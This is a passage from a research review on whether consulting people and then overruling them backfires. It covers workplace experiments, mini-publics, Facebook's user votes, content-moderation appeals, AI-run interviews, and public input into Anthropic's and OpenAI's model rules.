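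A further problem is that the managers, not the researchers, decided whom to overrule. Managers were more likely to overrule a worker whose choice was far from their own, so their favourite schedule, which made small gifts more expensive, applied to 74% of overruled workers. Corgnet and Hernán-González's figures for managers' choices imply that it applied to only about 41% of workers who were never consulted. Overruled workers may have given less partly because giving cost them more.

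The researchers addressed this problem by comparing overruled workers with workers who got their way. Overruled workers sacrificed $2.15 on average to make their gifts, and the others sacrificed $3.29, so the price of giving does not seem to explain that whole difference. But this comparison shows the benefit of being followed more than the harm of being asked. The published version of the experiment, Corgnet and Hernán-González (2014), also called *Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen*, likewise concludes that ignoring the worker's choice hurt managers by causing negative emotions and small gifts. To be sure that overruling was the cause, a researcher would have to choose at random which workers to overrule, a design that the 2011 paper mentions.

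Workers' feelings were consistent with their gifts. Of the workers a manager had consulted, 77% said that being asked produced positive emotions. Of those the manager then overruled, 75% reported negative emotions about being overruled. The good and bad reactions roughly cancelled out, with workers giving $3.48 on average when the manager had consulted them and $3.37 when the manager had not.

However, 60% of the workers who were never consulted also reported negative emotions. They knew that the manager could have asked them and had chosen not to, which resembles the refusals in the contests run by Hildreth and colleagues. Workers who had never heard of a consultation might have been more generous, and compared with them, the harm from asking and overruling would look larger.

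The result counts somewhat against Lind and Tyler. Each manager overruled a worker only once and had an acknowledged right to do so, which is hardly blatant bias. But the managers profited from larger gifts, so a worker could reasonably suspect them of choosing the schedule out of self-interest. An ordinary conflict of interest may therefore be enough to make consultation backfire when people are overruled.

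The managers seem to have known that overruling their workers could lower their own earnings. In the two sessions where researchers asked about expected earnings, managers who overruled their workers expected $13.20 on average, and thought they would have earned $14.70 by following them. When asked why, 60% of the managers who overruled a worker said their own schedule was better, either because it was fairer or because it would pay more. One typical answer was "His rule wasn't as good as mine". An AI company that consults the public after its staff have spent months on a draft may find it just as hard to accept the public's changes.

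### Does asking for a specific answer make disappointment worse?

A person who tells a decision-maker exactly what she wants also gives herself a standard for judging the result. Kuang, Li and Yang (2021), in *The Effects of Transparency and Voice on Managerial Decisions and Employee Effort*, studied this in groups of three. A manager divided a fixed amount between an owner and an employee, and earned more when the owner got more. The employee then received a fixed wage and chose how hard to work. Working harder was costly to the employee but benefited the other two. The researchers varied whether employees could first tell the manager how much they wanted, and whether they saw the manager's decision before choosing their effort.

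Managers gave more to employees who could say what they wanted, but only when the employees would see the decision. When employees had a voice, both their effort and how fair they considered the procedure depended on whether they received what they had asked for. This makes it harder to treat procedural fairness as separate from the result, at least when people have named a figure.

The cause is less certain because the employees chose their own requests. Someone who asks for a large share is more likely to be disappointed, and may also be less willing to work hard for other people. The result also seems to conflict with Kleine and colleagues' experiment, in which players who named a fair split became more generous even when they received a poor one. One obvious difference is that Kleine's decision-maker had no money at stake, while the manager in this experiment earned more by giving employees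 less.

This might be a reason for an AI developer to think about how it words its questions. If it asks whether a model should refuse a particular request, each respondent has a definite answer to compare with the published rule. If it asks what respondents worry about, it is easier for them to feel that the developer considered their concerns, but also easier for the developer to claim that it listened when it didn't.

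### Pretending to listen at work

Organisational researchers call it "pseudo-voice" when a manager invites employees' views without intending to consider them. A suggestion box that nobody opens is the standard example. The harm depends on whether employees notice, because if they don't, the manager may still gain goodwill from asking.

Researchers tried to measure the harm at a Dutch healthcare institution with several sites, where 137 of 325 invited employees completed a survey. Employees rated their opportunities to have a say, how far their manager disregarded their input, how often they spoke up and how much conflict there was in their team. The researchers treated the combination of more opportunity and more disregard as pseudo-voice. Employees who reported this combination tended to speak up less (p = .015), and those who spoke up less reported more conflict. The researchers concluded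 that employees who perceive pseudo-voice stop speaking up and get into conflict.

Ignored employees may stop speaking up. In Avery's laboratory experiment, whether students used their voice was linked to how useful they expected it to be, among other factors. But the survey gives little support to the stronger claim that asking backfires. Employees with more opportunity to have a say reported less conflict overall. The link between opportunity and speaking up was weaker among employees who perceived more disregard, but the published coefficients imply that it was still positive for those one standard deviation above average. For these employees, being ignored seems to have removed much of the benefit of being asked, but not to have made being asked harmful.

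The survey also contained few clear cases of pseudo-voice. Employees' ratings of their managers' disregard averaged 2.08 on a scale from 1 to 7, so most of them thought their managers listened. One of the questions meant to measure the opportunity to speak asked whether employees could influence decisions, which mixes voice with influence. Everyone answered only once, so the survey can't rule out that conflict discouraged people from speaking rather than the other way round.

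The 14 managers at the institution who answered some of the same questions rated their own disregard at 2.50, slightly higher than their employees rated it. Some managers may therefore be ignoring people without being caught, but this gets harder over time. An employee can excuse one suggestion that goes nowhere, but after the fifth will probably conclude that the manager isn't listening. Users have the same chance to notice a pattern when a company consults them regularly, as Facebook did for a few years by letting them vote on its policies.

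### What if a government ignores its own mini-public?

People who took no part in a consultation may also react when a government rejects the results. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, tested this with 3,102 people in Belgium. Some read about a hypothetical mini-public that the government had set up to advise it on transport, in versions that differed in how much of the advice the government adopted. Others read that the government had decided without a mini-public. Everyone then judged the decision-maker, the process and the policies, which together measured political support.

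Support tended to be higher with a mini-public than without one when the government adopted all its recommendations, and lower when it adopted none. This is better evidence of backfire than the evidence from managers and workers, because the researchers decided who read which story and registered their plans in advance. It also goes against Lind and Tyler's view, since rejecting the advice it had asked for was enough to cost the government support. A sceptical reader might still take that rejection as a sign that the government was never sincere.

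Van Dijk and Lefevere suggest that onlookers infer the government's motives from its response. When a government pays for a mini-public, they may think it cares what citizens think, but if it discards the results, they may conclude that it only wanted to appear to care. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that announced a consultation and then published rules that contradicted the results.

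The Irish experiment by Germann and colleagues found more favourable results for mini-publics. If the final decision followed the mini-public's advice in half the stories, the figures given earlier imply that perceived fairness still rose by about 0.4 points when the decision went against the advice. But the decision always went against what the respondent wanted, so when it also went against the advice, learning that a group of informed citizens agreed with them may have offset their annoyance at the decision. In some versions, a referendum made the final decision, and people may mind less when other voters overrule a mini-public than when the government that convened it does.

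Complete rejection is unusual in practice. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD review of 55 mini-publics, in which governments implemented all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in 50% and none in 10%. A study of 39 cases of citizen participation in Spain found full implementation in about 10% of cases and partial implementation in 80%. A government or company that adopts only some recommendations might choose the ones it already favoured. Whether the public thinks it listened or cherry-picked probably depends on which recommendations it left out.

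Stacy Ulbig's 2008 paper *Voice Is Not Enough* similarly argues that having a say does little for political trust unless people also feel they have some influence. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite the paper to support their own hypothesis. But people who already trust the government may be more inclined to believe they influenced it.

### Does a promise raise the standard?

People may judge a procedure partly by what they were led to expect. Kees van den Bos, Riël Vermunt and Henk Wilke tested this in two experiments published in 1996. They led some participants to expect a chance to give their opinion and others to expect none, then either met or broke that expectation. Participants who expected a voice thought it unfair not to get one, but those who expected none did not show the usual preference for voice.

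The researchers explained this by a rule of consistency, under which people expect a procedure to stay the same over time. An unexpected change can look arbitrary even when it gives people something they would normally like. This may also help explain why Hildreth and colleagues found only a small difference between people who had a voice and people who had never heard of one.

The 1996 experiments tested whether people got to speak, not whether anyone acted on what they said. They therefore don't show that a broken promise of influence causes the same resentment, though it would be surprising if it didn't. A company that asks users to "help decide" how its model behaves promises more than one that asks for comments on a finished draft, so only the first breaks its promise if both leave the draft unchanged.

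A company can also make an implied promise through its past behavior. If it changes its rules after each of its first two consultations, people will reasonably expect the third to matter too. A company that consults people well and then stops may disappoint them more than one that never consulted anyone.

### Why does a powerless voice help in some experiments?

In several experiments described earlier, including the one by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, people benefited from speaking even though it changed nothing. The table compares these studies with those in which speaking without influence had worse results.

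| Study | What people knew about their influence | Repetition | Effort asked | Stake | Reasons for the decision | Effect of an ineffective voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lind, Kanfer and Earley | The goal was final | Once | A brief comment | A work target | Information about the task varied | Better than silence |
| Kleine and colleagues | A neutral player would decide | Once | A number or a short message | Part of €10 | Not varied | Usually better than silence |
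| Folger (1977) | The manager would decide | Several rounds | A brief opinion | Modest pay | Not varied | Could be worse than silence when pay stayed low |
| Corgnet and Hernán-González | The manager would decide | Once | Choosing one of five schedules | Up to $18 | None | Probably worse than silence |
| Dutch healthcare survey | Not measured | Continuing | Everyday suggestions | Conditions at work | Not measured | Smaller benefit, no clear harm |
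| Van Dijk and Lefevere | Not varied | One decision | None from respondents | A hypothetical transport policy | Not varied | Worse than no mini-public |

None of the five conditions in the middle columns neatly separates the studies with good results from those with bad ones. Repetition probably matters, because Folger found that consultation backfired when people kept getting bad outcomes, but a single refusal was enough in two of the other studies. The stakes were small in almost every study. Van Dijk and Lefevere's respondents had nothing at stake and made no effort themselves, but they reacted badly on behalf of those who did.

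Two other features fit the results better: whether people could still hope to change the decision when they spoke, and whether the listener stood to gain from refusing them. In Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment, students spoke after the goal was fixed, to an experimenter with no obvious interest in turning them down. In Kleine's, players could still hope for influence, but the player they addressed had no money at stake. In Corgnet and Hernán-González's, workers could hope for influence and their managers had money at stake.

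The ultimatum games described earlier show the same pattern. Speaking made players hold out for more money only when the proposer they addressed could still change the offer and would keep whatever he didn't give away. On this reading, a hearing does most harm when it raises people's hopes and the listener stands to gain by disappointing them.

This is only the most likely reading, because it depends on comparing experiments that differ in many other ways. Researchers deliberately varied a few of the conditions. Folger varied whether pay improved, Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke varied what participants expected, and Van Dijk and Lefevere varied how much advice the government took. Folger and his colleagues also later examined what peers thought. But the managers in Corgnet and Hernán-González's experiment made their own choices, and the Dutch survey only recorded what employees perceived.

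None of the studies in the table isolated the effect of how honest the decision-maker was about people's influence, how much work people were asked to do, or how much they had to lose. The evidence that effort matters comes mainly from Avery and Quiñones's finding about students who kept talking after being denied a chance to speak, and those students may already have been resentful. A person who spends three weekends in a citizens' assembly would plausibly mind being ignored more than a person who spends ten minutes on a survey, but these experiments do not show this.

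There is slightly more evidence about giving reasons. Kuang and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Theresa Libby in which employees performed better when they could comment on a budget and also received an explanation of it. Because these employees had both a voice and an explanation, the result doesn't establish that an explanation would make up for being overruled. A weak explanation might even make being overruled worse, because people who have just argued their case well are well placed to notice its flaws.

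### Where an AI company is most exposed

Ignoring the results of a one-off anonymous survey is probably low risk. Answering takes little effort, most respondents will never compare their answers with the final rules, and they have only mild preferences on many of the questions. The company may gain little goodwill from the survey, but ignoring the results is unlikely to anger many people.

The risk should be greater when the company has a commercial interest in the answer. Suppose it asks users whether its chatbot should encourage longer conversations, most say no, and it keeps encouraging them because people who talk longer are more likely to pay. Users can easily guess why. If the company asks how the chatbot should discuss a religious holiday and rejects the most popular answer, its motives are less obvious, and users may more readily believe it had a good reason.

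Some participants will also know far more about the outcome than a typical respondent. Disability groups, teachers' unions and civil liberties organisations may spend weeks preparing detailed comments, and they will check the published rules against them. They are also likely to be consulted again, to discuss the result with each other and to have members who trust their judgement. Ignoring these groups therefore combines repeated consultation, effort and critical peers, and they are also the participants best able to tell journalists and legislators that they were ignored.

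## Do people respond to a voice in the same way when a technology company or an algorithm decides?

In most of the experiments described so far, the decision came from an experimenter, a manager or a government. AI companies differ because their users don't elect them and rarely deal with a human employee, and because an AI may do the listening as well. Only a few studies have looked at technology companies or algorithms, and many of those compare one kind of participation with another rather than with having no say. They suggest that, as elsewhere, a chance to speak does little to reconcile people to a result they dislike. A small amount of real control seems to help more. Some people are also less willing to take part if they learn that AI will run the process.

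### Facebook lets its users vote

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook let users vote on its rules and data policy. In *A Democracy called Facebook?*, Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos describe this as the only large-scale attempt they know of to make a social media company's data policy democratic.

Facebook's scheme for letting users vote on its policies followed a protest in early 2009, when the company changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information for advertising indefinitely after they had left the site. About 150,000 users joined a group against the change, according to *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012), by the privacy organisation EPIC, and Facebook withdrew the new terms. In late February, Facebook (2009) announced that users could comment on a new set of documents for 30 days and then vote on them. The result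 would bind the company if more than 30% of active users voted, and would otherwise be advisory. Later changes would also go to a vote if they attracted more than 7,000 comments, but product decisions would not.

Julius Harper, who co-founded the protest group, said in the company's press release that the decision should do a lot to restore trust. But Greenemeier's *Will Facebook let members vote on proposed changes?* reported that Harper and several other users thought the promise was hollow, because millions of people were unlikely to weigh in on any one issue. They turned out to be right in all three votes. The figures below come from Engelmann and colleagues, the Associated Press (2009), the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* and Facebook's own announcements.

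| Vote | Active users | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Votes cast | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | About 600,000 (0.3%) | 74% for the new documents | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 270 million | 342,632 (0.04%) | 87% for keeping the old ones | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 1.06 billion | 318 million | 668,872 (0.06%) | 88% for keeping the old ones | Adopted the new ones and ended voting |

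All three times, Facebook did what it had proposed, whether or not the voters agreed. After the 2009 vote, the company told users it would consider lowering the threshold. Three years later the threshold was still 30%, and because the site had grown, the number of votes needed had more than quadrupled.

Some threshold is easy to defend. Without one, the 589,141 people who voted to keep the old documents in December 2012 could have set the rules for a billion others, and people who vote in such a ballot probably feel more strongly than those who don't. Facebook could also have dealt with this problem by asking a random sample of users and promising to follow their answer, much as the municipality did in the Dutch experiments on mini-publics.

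The company gave different reasons for ending the votes. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (June 2012), Schrage wrote that Facebook now answered to regulators in several countries and had become a public company, so it would review whether the process still served its purpose. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (November 2012), Schrage added that the 7,000-comment rule had encouraged quantity over quality. There is some truth in this. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from around the time of the final vote and found that many people had copied and pasted the same text, sometimes a legal declaration that they wrongly believed would stop Facebook from using their data. But copying and pasting was a sensible response to a rule under which only the number of comments counted towards a vote.

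Many users may not have known about the votes, so low turnout doesn't prove that they were indifferent. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) said that Facebook had made substantial efforts to tell people through emails and their news feeds. But Engelmann and colleagues found complaints from users who had learned of the final vote only after it closed, from messages in a spam folder or an inbox they rarely used. They also point to a 2010 experiment on 61 million Facebook users, in which messages on the site increased turnout in the US congressional elections. Facebook didn't use the same methods for its own votes, even though it knew they could increase turnout.

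Facebook's votes are weak evidence about the effects of voice, since nobody measured how fair users thought the process was or compared them with users of a site that held no votes. Turnout fell sharply between 2009 and June 2012, which might reflect resignation, poor publicity or duller proposals. Facebook then overrode the June result, and six months later almost twice as many people voted. If being overruled mainly made people give up, we would expect fewer voters, but the December vote also had more at stake because it concerned the right to vote itself.

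We also can't tell much from Facebook's continued growth, since more than 99% of users never voted. The clearest opposition came from organised groups. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems set up a website that helped gather the comments needed to force the June vote. EPIC and another organisation urged Mark Zuckerberg to withdraw the final proposal.

Users seem to have had more influence through their comments, which gave them only a voice, than through their votes, which supposedly gave them decision control. Schrage wrote in June 2012 that Facebook had processed more than 150,000 comments since the scheme began and made dozens of substantive changes in response. Another round of comments that winter led the company to clarify how it shared information with its affiliates. This is Facebook's own account, and the company chose which comments to act on.

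Critics doubted Facebook's motives from the beginning. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* quotes researchers who called the 2009 vote "democracy theatre" and suspected it was meant to ward off criticism. Facebook had published the turnout threshold in advance, so it didn't misstate the rules. But even its highest turnout was only about a hundredth of the number required. An AI company that offers control on a similar condition should expect similar suspicion.

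### Appeals and juries on social media

Few people have much at stake in a site's terms of service, but someone whose post a platform has removed usually has a definite grievance, and an appeal gives that person a voice. In 2020 Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios published an online experiment on whether appeals improve people's view of automated content moderation. Participants responded to an unfavourable decision, and the researchers varied whether and how they could appeal. Compared with having no appeal, no form of appeal made the decision seem fairer or the system more accountable or trustworthy, and none made participants feel more in control.

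This result is unusual because the experiment included people with no voice, and most of the psychological research would lead us to expect at least a small gain in perceived fairness. Participants' appeals suggest a reason. They disputed the decision itself, but also the use of automation, the platform's inconsistency and the whole aim of moderating content. People who think an algorithm shouldn't be judging them have little reason to feel respected when they can appeal to the company that runs it. The paper's title quotes the view that "At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants". People who believe this have already decided whether to trust the company, so on the uncertainty account, voice should matter less to them.

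A platform could also let other users decide. In another 2020 paper, Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang set up "digital juries", in which users decided moderation cases either by voting separately or by discussing the case first. Participants thought this was more procedurally just than the way platforms usually moderate content, but disagreed about whether the platform should have to follow a jury's verdict. The participants had all served on a jury, whereas most users of a platform with juries would only hear about the verdicts.

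In a 2022 experiment on how such onlookers react, Christina Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and randomly attributed them to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than juries or algorithms. Whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it, as in the Swedish experiments by Esaiasson and his colleagues.

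In the Irish and Dutch experiments, onlookers thought better of decisions when ordinary citizens had taken part. Those experiments compared citizens with politicians, whom many people distrust, while Pan and colleagues compared users with independent experts, which may explain the different results. An AI company shouldn't assume that its users would rather have other users write its rules. Depending on the subject, they might prefer doctors, lawyers or teachers.

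### A little control over an algorithm

People respond better when they can change what an algorithm does. In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published a laboratory study in which an algorithm divided goods among group members. Explaining the algorithm's standards of fairness did not on its own make the division seem fairer, and explaining how it reached the result had mixed effects. Letting the group adjust the division consistently made it seem fairer. Participants could move goods to the people who wanted them most, and by trying to improve the division they learned why none would suit everybody.

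Even slight control over an algorithm can make people more willing to use it. In experiments published in 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey offered participants money for accurate forecasts and had them choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm they knew was imperfect. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed had little effect on this choice.

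If people wanted control only to correct the algorithm's mistakes, they should have preferred a larger adjustment to a small one. The result is closer to Van Prooijen's finding that people who lack autonomy seem to want control for its own sake. But it is still evidence about decision control, because participants could change the forecast.

These studies give AI companies a reason to offer more settings as well as more surveys. A user who dislikes how much a model hedges its answers might mind less if she could turn the hedging down a little, even if she had no say in the default. This is an inference from tasks in which people adjusted a forecast or a division of goods, and it doesn't extend to hard rules, such as one against helping with weapons, because a company can't let each user adjust those.

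For hard rules, any control would have to be collective. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, tried this with 114 American internet users. Participants saw how a language model interpreted a clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with an AI and then with each other, and used tokens to vote on how future models should handle such material. The researchers varied how tokens turned into votes, and whether everyone had equal numbers of tokens or a fifth of participants held 80% of them.

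Suppose ten people share 100 tokens. Two of them have 40 each, and the other eight have 2.5 each. If every token is worth one vote, a large holder has 16 times the influence of a small holder when both spend all their tokens on one option. Under quadratic voting, the number of votes is the square root of the tokens spent, so the advantage is only four times. Sharma and colleagues report that quadratic voting strengthened participants' sense that the process was democratic and politically equal.

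Every participant had a vote, so the experiment doesn't show whether people with a vote respond differently from people without one. Some participants doubted that anyone would apply the results to a real model, and suggested that governments set guidelines to make sure this happens. A carefully designed ballot can't remove that doubt if the company is still free to ignore the result.

### Being heard by an AI

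An AI interviewer can talk at length with thousands of people, which would cost far too much with human interviewers. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people feel heard by a machine, and whether feeling heard makes them accept a decision that goes against them.

The researchers recruited 181 Americans from an online research panel. Participants voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for hiring domestic applicants over foreign ones. About half had already completed a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives, their work and their views on these subjects. After voting, about half of the participants saw an interactive display of the people who had been interviewed, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted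 they would support the proposal. They had to open three profiles of people with different views, and could read and hear extracts from their interviews. On average they opened four profiles and listened to six minutes of audio.

Participants had both the interview and the display, only one of them, or neither. All of them then read on the website that the group had decided against what they wanted on all three proposals, but these decisions were simulated. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far each condition's average differed from that of participants who had neither.

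| Measure | Interview only | Display only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt heard | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Trusted the process and its results | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Understood the decisions | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Willing to abide by the decisions | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

The interview made people feel more heard, but its effects on trust, understanding and willingness to comply could easily be due to chance. The display clearly improved trust and understanding. Its effect on willingness to comply was less certain (p = .06).

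Most of the gain in feeling heard came from one of the three questions that Fulay and colleagues used to measure it, and answers to the three did not agree closely. People who had done the interview agreed more strongly that they had felt heard, by about two points on a seven-point scale. They were not detectably more likely to think that their input was valuable or that the proposals reflected their views. After talking about themselves for 45 minutes, people may say they felt heard without believing that what they said mattered.

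Interviews may also not have been assigned at random. The paper calls the experiment randomised, but it describes inviting people back after their interviews and recruiting new people for the groups without one, with no mention of a random draw. The interviewed participants had therefore all finished a long interview and returned about a week later, and they may have been more patient or more interested in politics than the newcomers. The researchers adjusted for demographics, political orientation and initial opinions, which may not capture such differences. The results for the display are more reliable if chance decided who saw it within each group, as the researchers' description suggests.

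Most surprisingly, the interview seems to have weakened the benefit of the display. The display raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not been interviewed, but by only 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53) among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested in the process and reacted more negatively when the decisions went against them. That would resemble the frustration effect.

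The evidence for this is thin. The paper reports a 90% interval of −0.95 to −0.11 for this difference. The more usual 95% interval would run from about −1.03 to −0.03, which only just excludes zero, and the researchers tested the same kind of difference on many other measures. The two groups may also have differed from the start, for the reasons above. Another possible explanation is that people who had done the interview saw their own profile in the display, and some told the researchers they weren't sure anybody else had looked at it. If that uncertainty reduced their trust, the company could address it by showing people that someone had read or heard what they said.

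The display helped because it gave participants reasons for the decision and evidence that the people on the other side were real. Participants who didn't see it often described the process as opaque, and some wondered whether the votes were genuine. The display therefore worked more like an explanation than a voice. A company could offer a similar explanation by publishing the arguments on both sides of a rule, without interviewing every user.

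However, the researchers had slanted the display to fit the simulated result. Participants who wanted a $30 minimum wage saw profiles whose predicted support for it averaged 41%, while those who opposed it saw profiles averaging 63%. A company reporting a real decision couldn't honestly select profiles this way. If it had overruled most of the public, an accurate display would show users who disagreed with the decision that most people agreed with them, which might well reduce their trust.

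Everyone in the experiment also had a vote and believed that other participants had outvoted them. The study therefore shows only what an interview adds to a vote, and leaves open what it would add for people who otherwise have no say. Neither a company nor an algorithm made the final decision. The study does suggest that a longer and more personal consultation isn't enough to win acceptance, since a 45-minute interview goes much deeper than an online survey but produced no clear increase in willingness to comply. With only 181 participants, however, the experiment could have missed a modest increase.

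### Does it matter if AI runs the process?

An AI conducted every interview in this experiment, so we can't tell whether a human interviewer would have done better. In follow-up conversations, some participants said the AI was easier to talk to than a person who might judge them. Others worried that it would change their words or miss what they were feeling. They were comfortable with AI collecting and summarising opinions, but did not want it to make the final decision.

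In *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), 1,205 Germans read about the choice of sites for wind turbines. In one version, a citizens' council selected the areas. In the other, an AI proposed them, using technical data and data on how willing local people would be to accept turbines. Public officials gave the final approval in both.

Respondents rated the council slightly higher on input legitimacy, which the researchers measured with statements such as "people like me could contribute their opinions". But the researchers detected no difference in how fair, satisfactory and appropriate respondents thought the process was, or in how willing they were to accept the decision. Replacing citizens who speak with data about what citizens would accept seems to have made little difference to these onlookers.

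This finding calls for caution because respondents may hardly have noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the part played by interest groups such as politicians, residents and investors at an average of nearly 3.9 for the council and just over 3.6 for the AI. The two versions also differed in more than one way, so a belief that AI is objective could have made up for the loss of a real discussion. The researchers collected their data in summer 2022, before ChatGPT made most people familiar with this kind of technology, and nobody in the survey was affected by the decision.

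People seem to mind AI more when they have to take part themselves. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans in February 2025 about online discussions of public policy. Each respondent read about six tasks, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or choosing participants. The researchers randomly attributed three to AI tools and three to people. When people did the task, 47% of answers expressed some willingness to join the discussion and 57% expected it to be of good quality. When AI did it, the figures were 40% and 48%. The quality measure included whether people like the respondent would struggle to be heard.

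The researchers call this the "AI penalty". Among 761 respondents who had shown little or no interest in at least one discussion with AI, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

Respondents only read short descriptions, and some might change their minds after trying such a system. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge research in which participants sometimes preferred the results of AI-run discussions to those of human-run ones. But they point out that people in such studies have agreed to take part, often for money, so the studies leave out those who would stay away. The experiment by Fulay and colleagues has the same limitation, because its participants had all signed up for paid online research.

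The people who stay away tend to be more worried about AI. On a seven-point scale, attributing a task to AI lowered willingness to take part by 0.30 points on average, and each extra point of concern about AI's risks added 0.13 to that reduction. For someone two points more worried than average, the reduction would be about 0.56 points. It was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI or who thought it could have human qualities such as a sense of humour.

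This bias might not matter much in a discussion of wind turbines or school mergers. But an AI company that used AI to consult the public about its model's values would lose people because of their views on the subject of the consultation. The participants would probably be friendlier to AI than the public as a whole, so their answers would be less informative, and the people most worried about the company's models would be the least likely to have a say.

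## How much have public consultations changed the values AI developers set?

AI developers have consulted the public about their models' values since 2023, and a few rules have changed as a result. The clearest example in a commercial model is one principle about disability. OpenAI says it has adopted several changes, but they are hard to identify in its current rules. None of the companies has reported measuring whether a consultation made people more willing to accept the rules that followed. The closest measurement comes from the moral graph study by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, which did not train a model.

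### Americans write a constitution for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that promotes public input into technology, asked 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The participants roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, although the researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI.

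Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on principles Anthropic already used. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that can't be met through a constitution, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events, 275 statements remained.

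*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that this process involves a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues tried to limit the majority's power by sorting participants into two groups by how they voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Suppose everyone in the larger group, which had nearly two-thirds of the participants, agreed with a statement, but only 40% of the smaller group did. The statement would have 79% support overall but would score only 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, below the cut-off of about 0.72, so it would not have entered the constitution.

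The researchers kept the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. About half the concepts in the two texts overlapped. The public's text put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The lack of overlap in the other half doesn't necessarily mean that the public and Anthropic disagreed, since Anthropic's staff may have left out a principle about accessibility because nobody thought of it. Consultations are useful for finding such gaps.

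To see whether the wording mattered, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The models scored within half a point of each other on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. People who talked to both models found them about equally helpful but rated Anthropic's slightly higher for harmlessness. That difference was barely statistically significant, and is equivalent on the researchers' rating system to Anthropic's model being preferred in about 53% of comparisons.

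The model trained on the public's constitution expressed opinions slightly less like the public's than the other model did. On a test based on American opinion surveys, it matched every political group two or three percentage points less well, probably because it declined to take a side more often. This makes sense if people with firm opinions about gun control still want a chatbot to stay out of the argument. A developer that relied on ordinary opinion polls could have missed that preference.

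Both models were for research. According to Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3, the project led to one addition to the constitution of its commercial models, a principle encouraging respect for disability rights. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains its reasoning, so it is now harder to attribute particular lines to the public.

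The instructions had told participants that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, and that the researchers wanted the chatbot to behave in line with the public's values. Huang and colleagues suggest that the high level of agreement makes it less likely that any group would reject the constitution. This prediction is plausible, but they don't report asking participants whether they accepted the result.

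### OpenAI compares people's choices with its own rules

OpenAI said in February 2025 that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes to its Model Spec. The larger exercise it published that August differed from the public constitution because participants did not write rules or read the existing ones.

Participants lived in 19 countries, and about a third were in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each saw 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or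 graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. A reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Model Spec and tested whether they would bring its rankings closer to people's. A researcher also read the answers and drafted changes by hand, and noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

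OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not check the final versions with participants, and it acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted what they wanted.

OpenAI's reasons for caution include targeted political persuasion on a large scale and the possible effects of erotica on children's safety and users' emotional reliance. OpenAI therefore seems to have been reluctant to change some of the rules on which it and the public disagreed most. This is defensible, because participants judged one response at a time and may not have considered the effects of a model giving the same response to millions of people. But OpenAI could have explained that concern to participants and asked them again.

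OpenAI said the adopted changes would appear in the next version of the Model Spec. They have been difficult to trace since then, partly because OpenAI had already stopped publishing a post about every update and instead directs readers to the document's website. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that public feedback had led to many changes since the first version, but it jointly credited feedback forms, public criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input. Anyone can compare the published versions, but a new passage that matches what participants wanted could still have come from a user's complaint or an employee's proposal.

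New products also lead to changes. OpenAI gives rules for AI agents and for users under 18 as examples. It based the survey's requests on principles that included neither subject.

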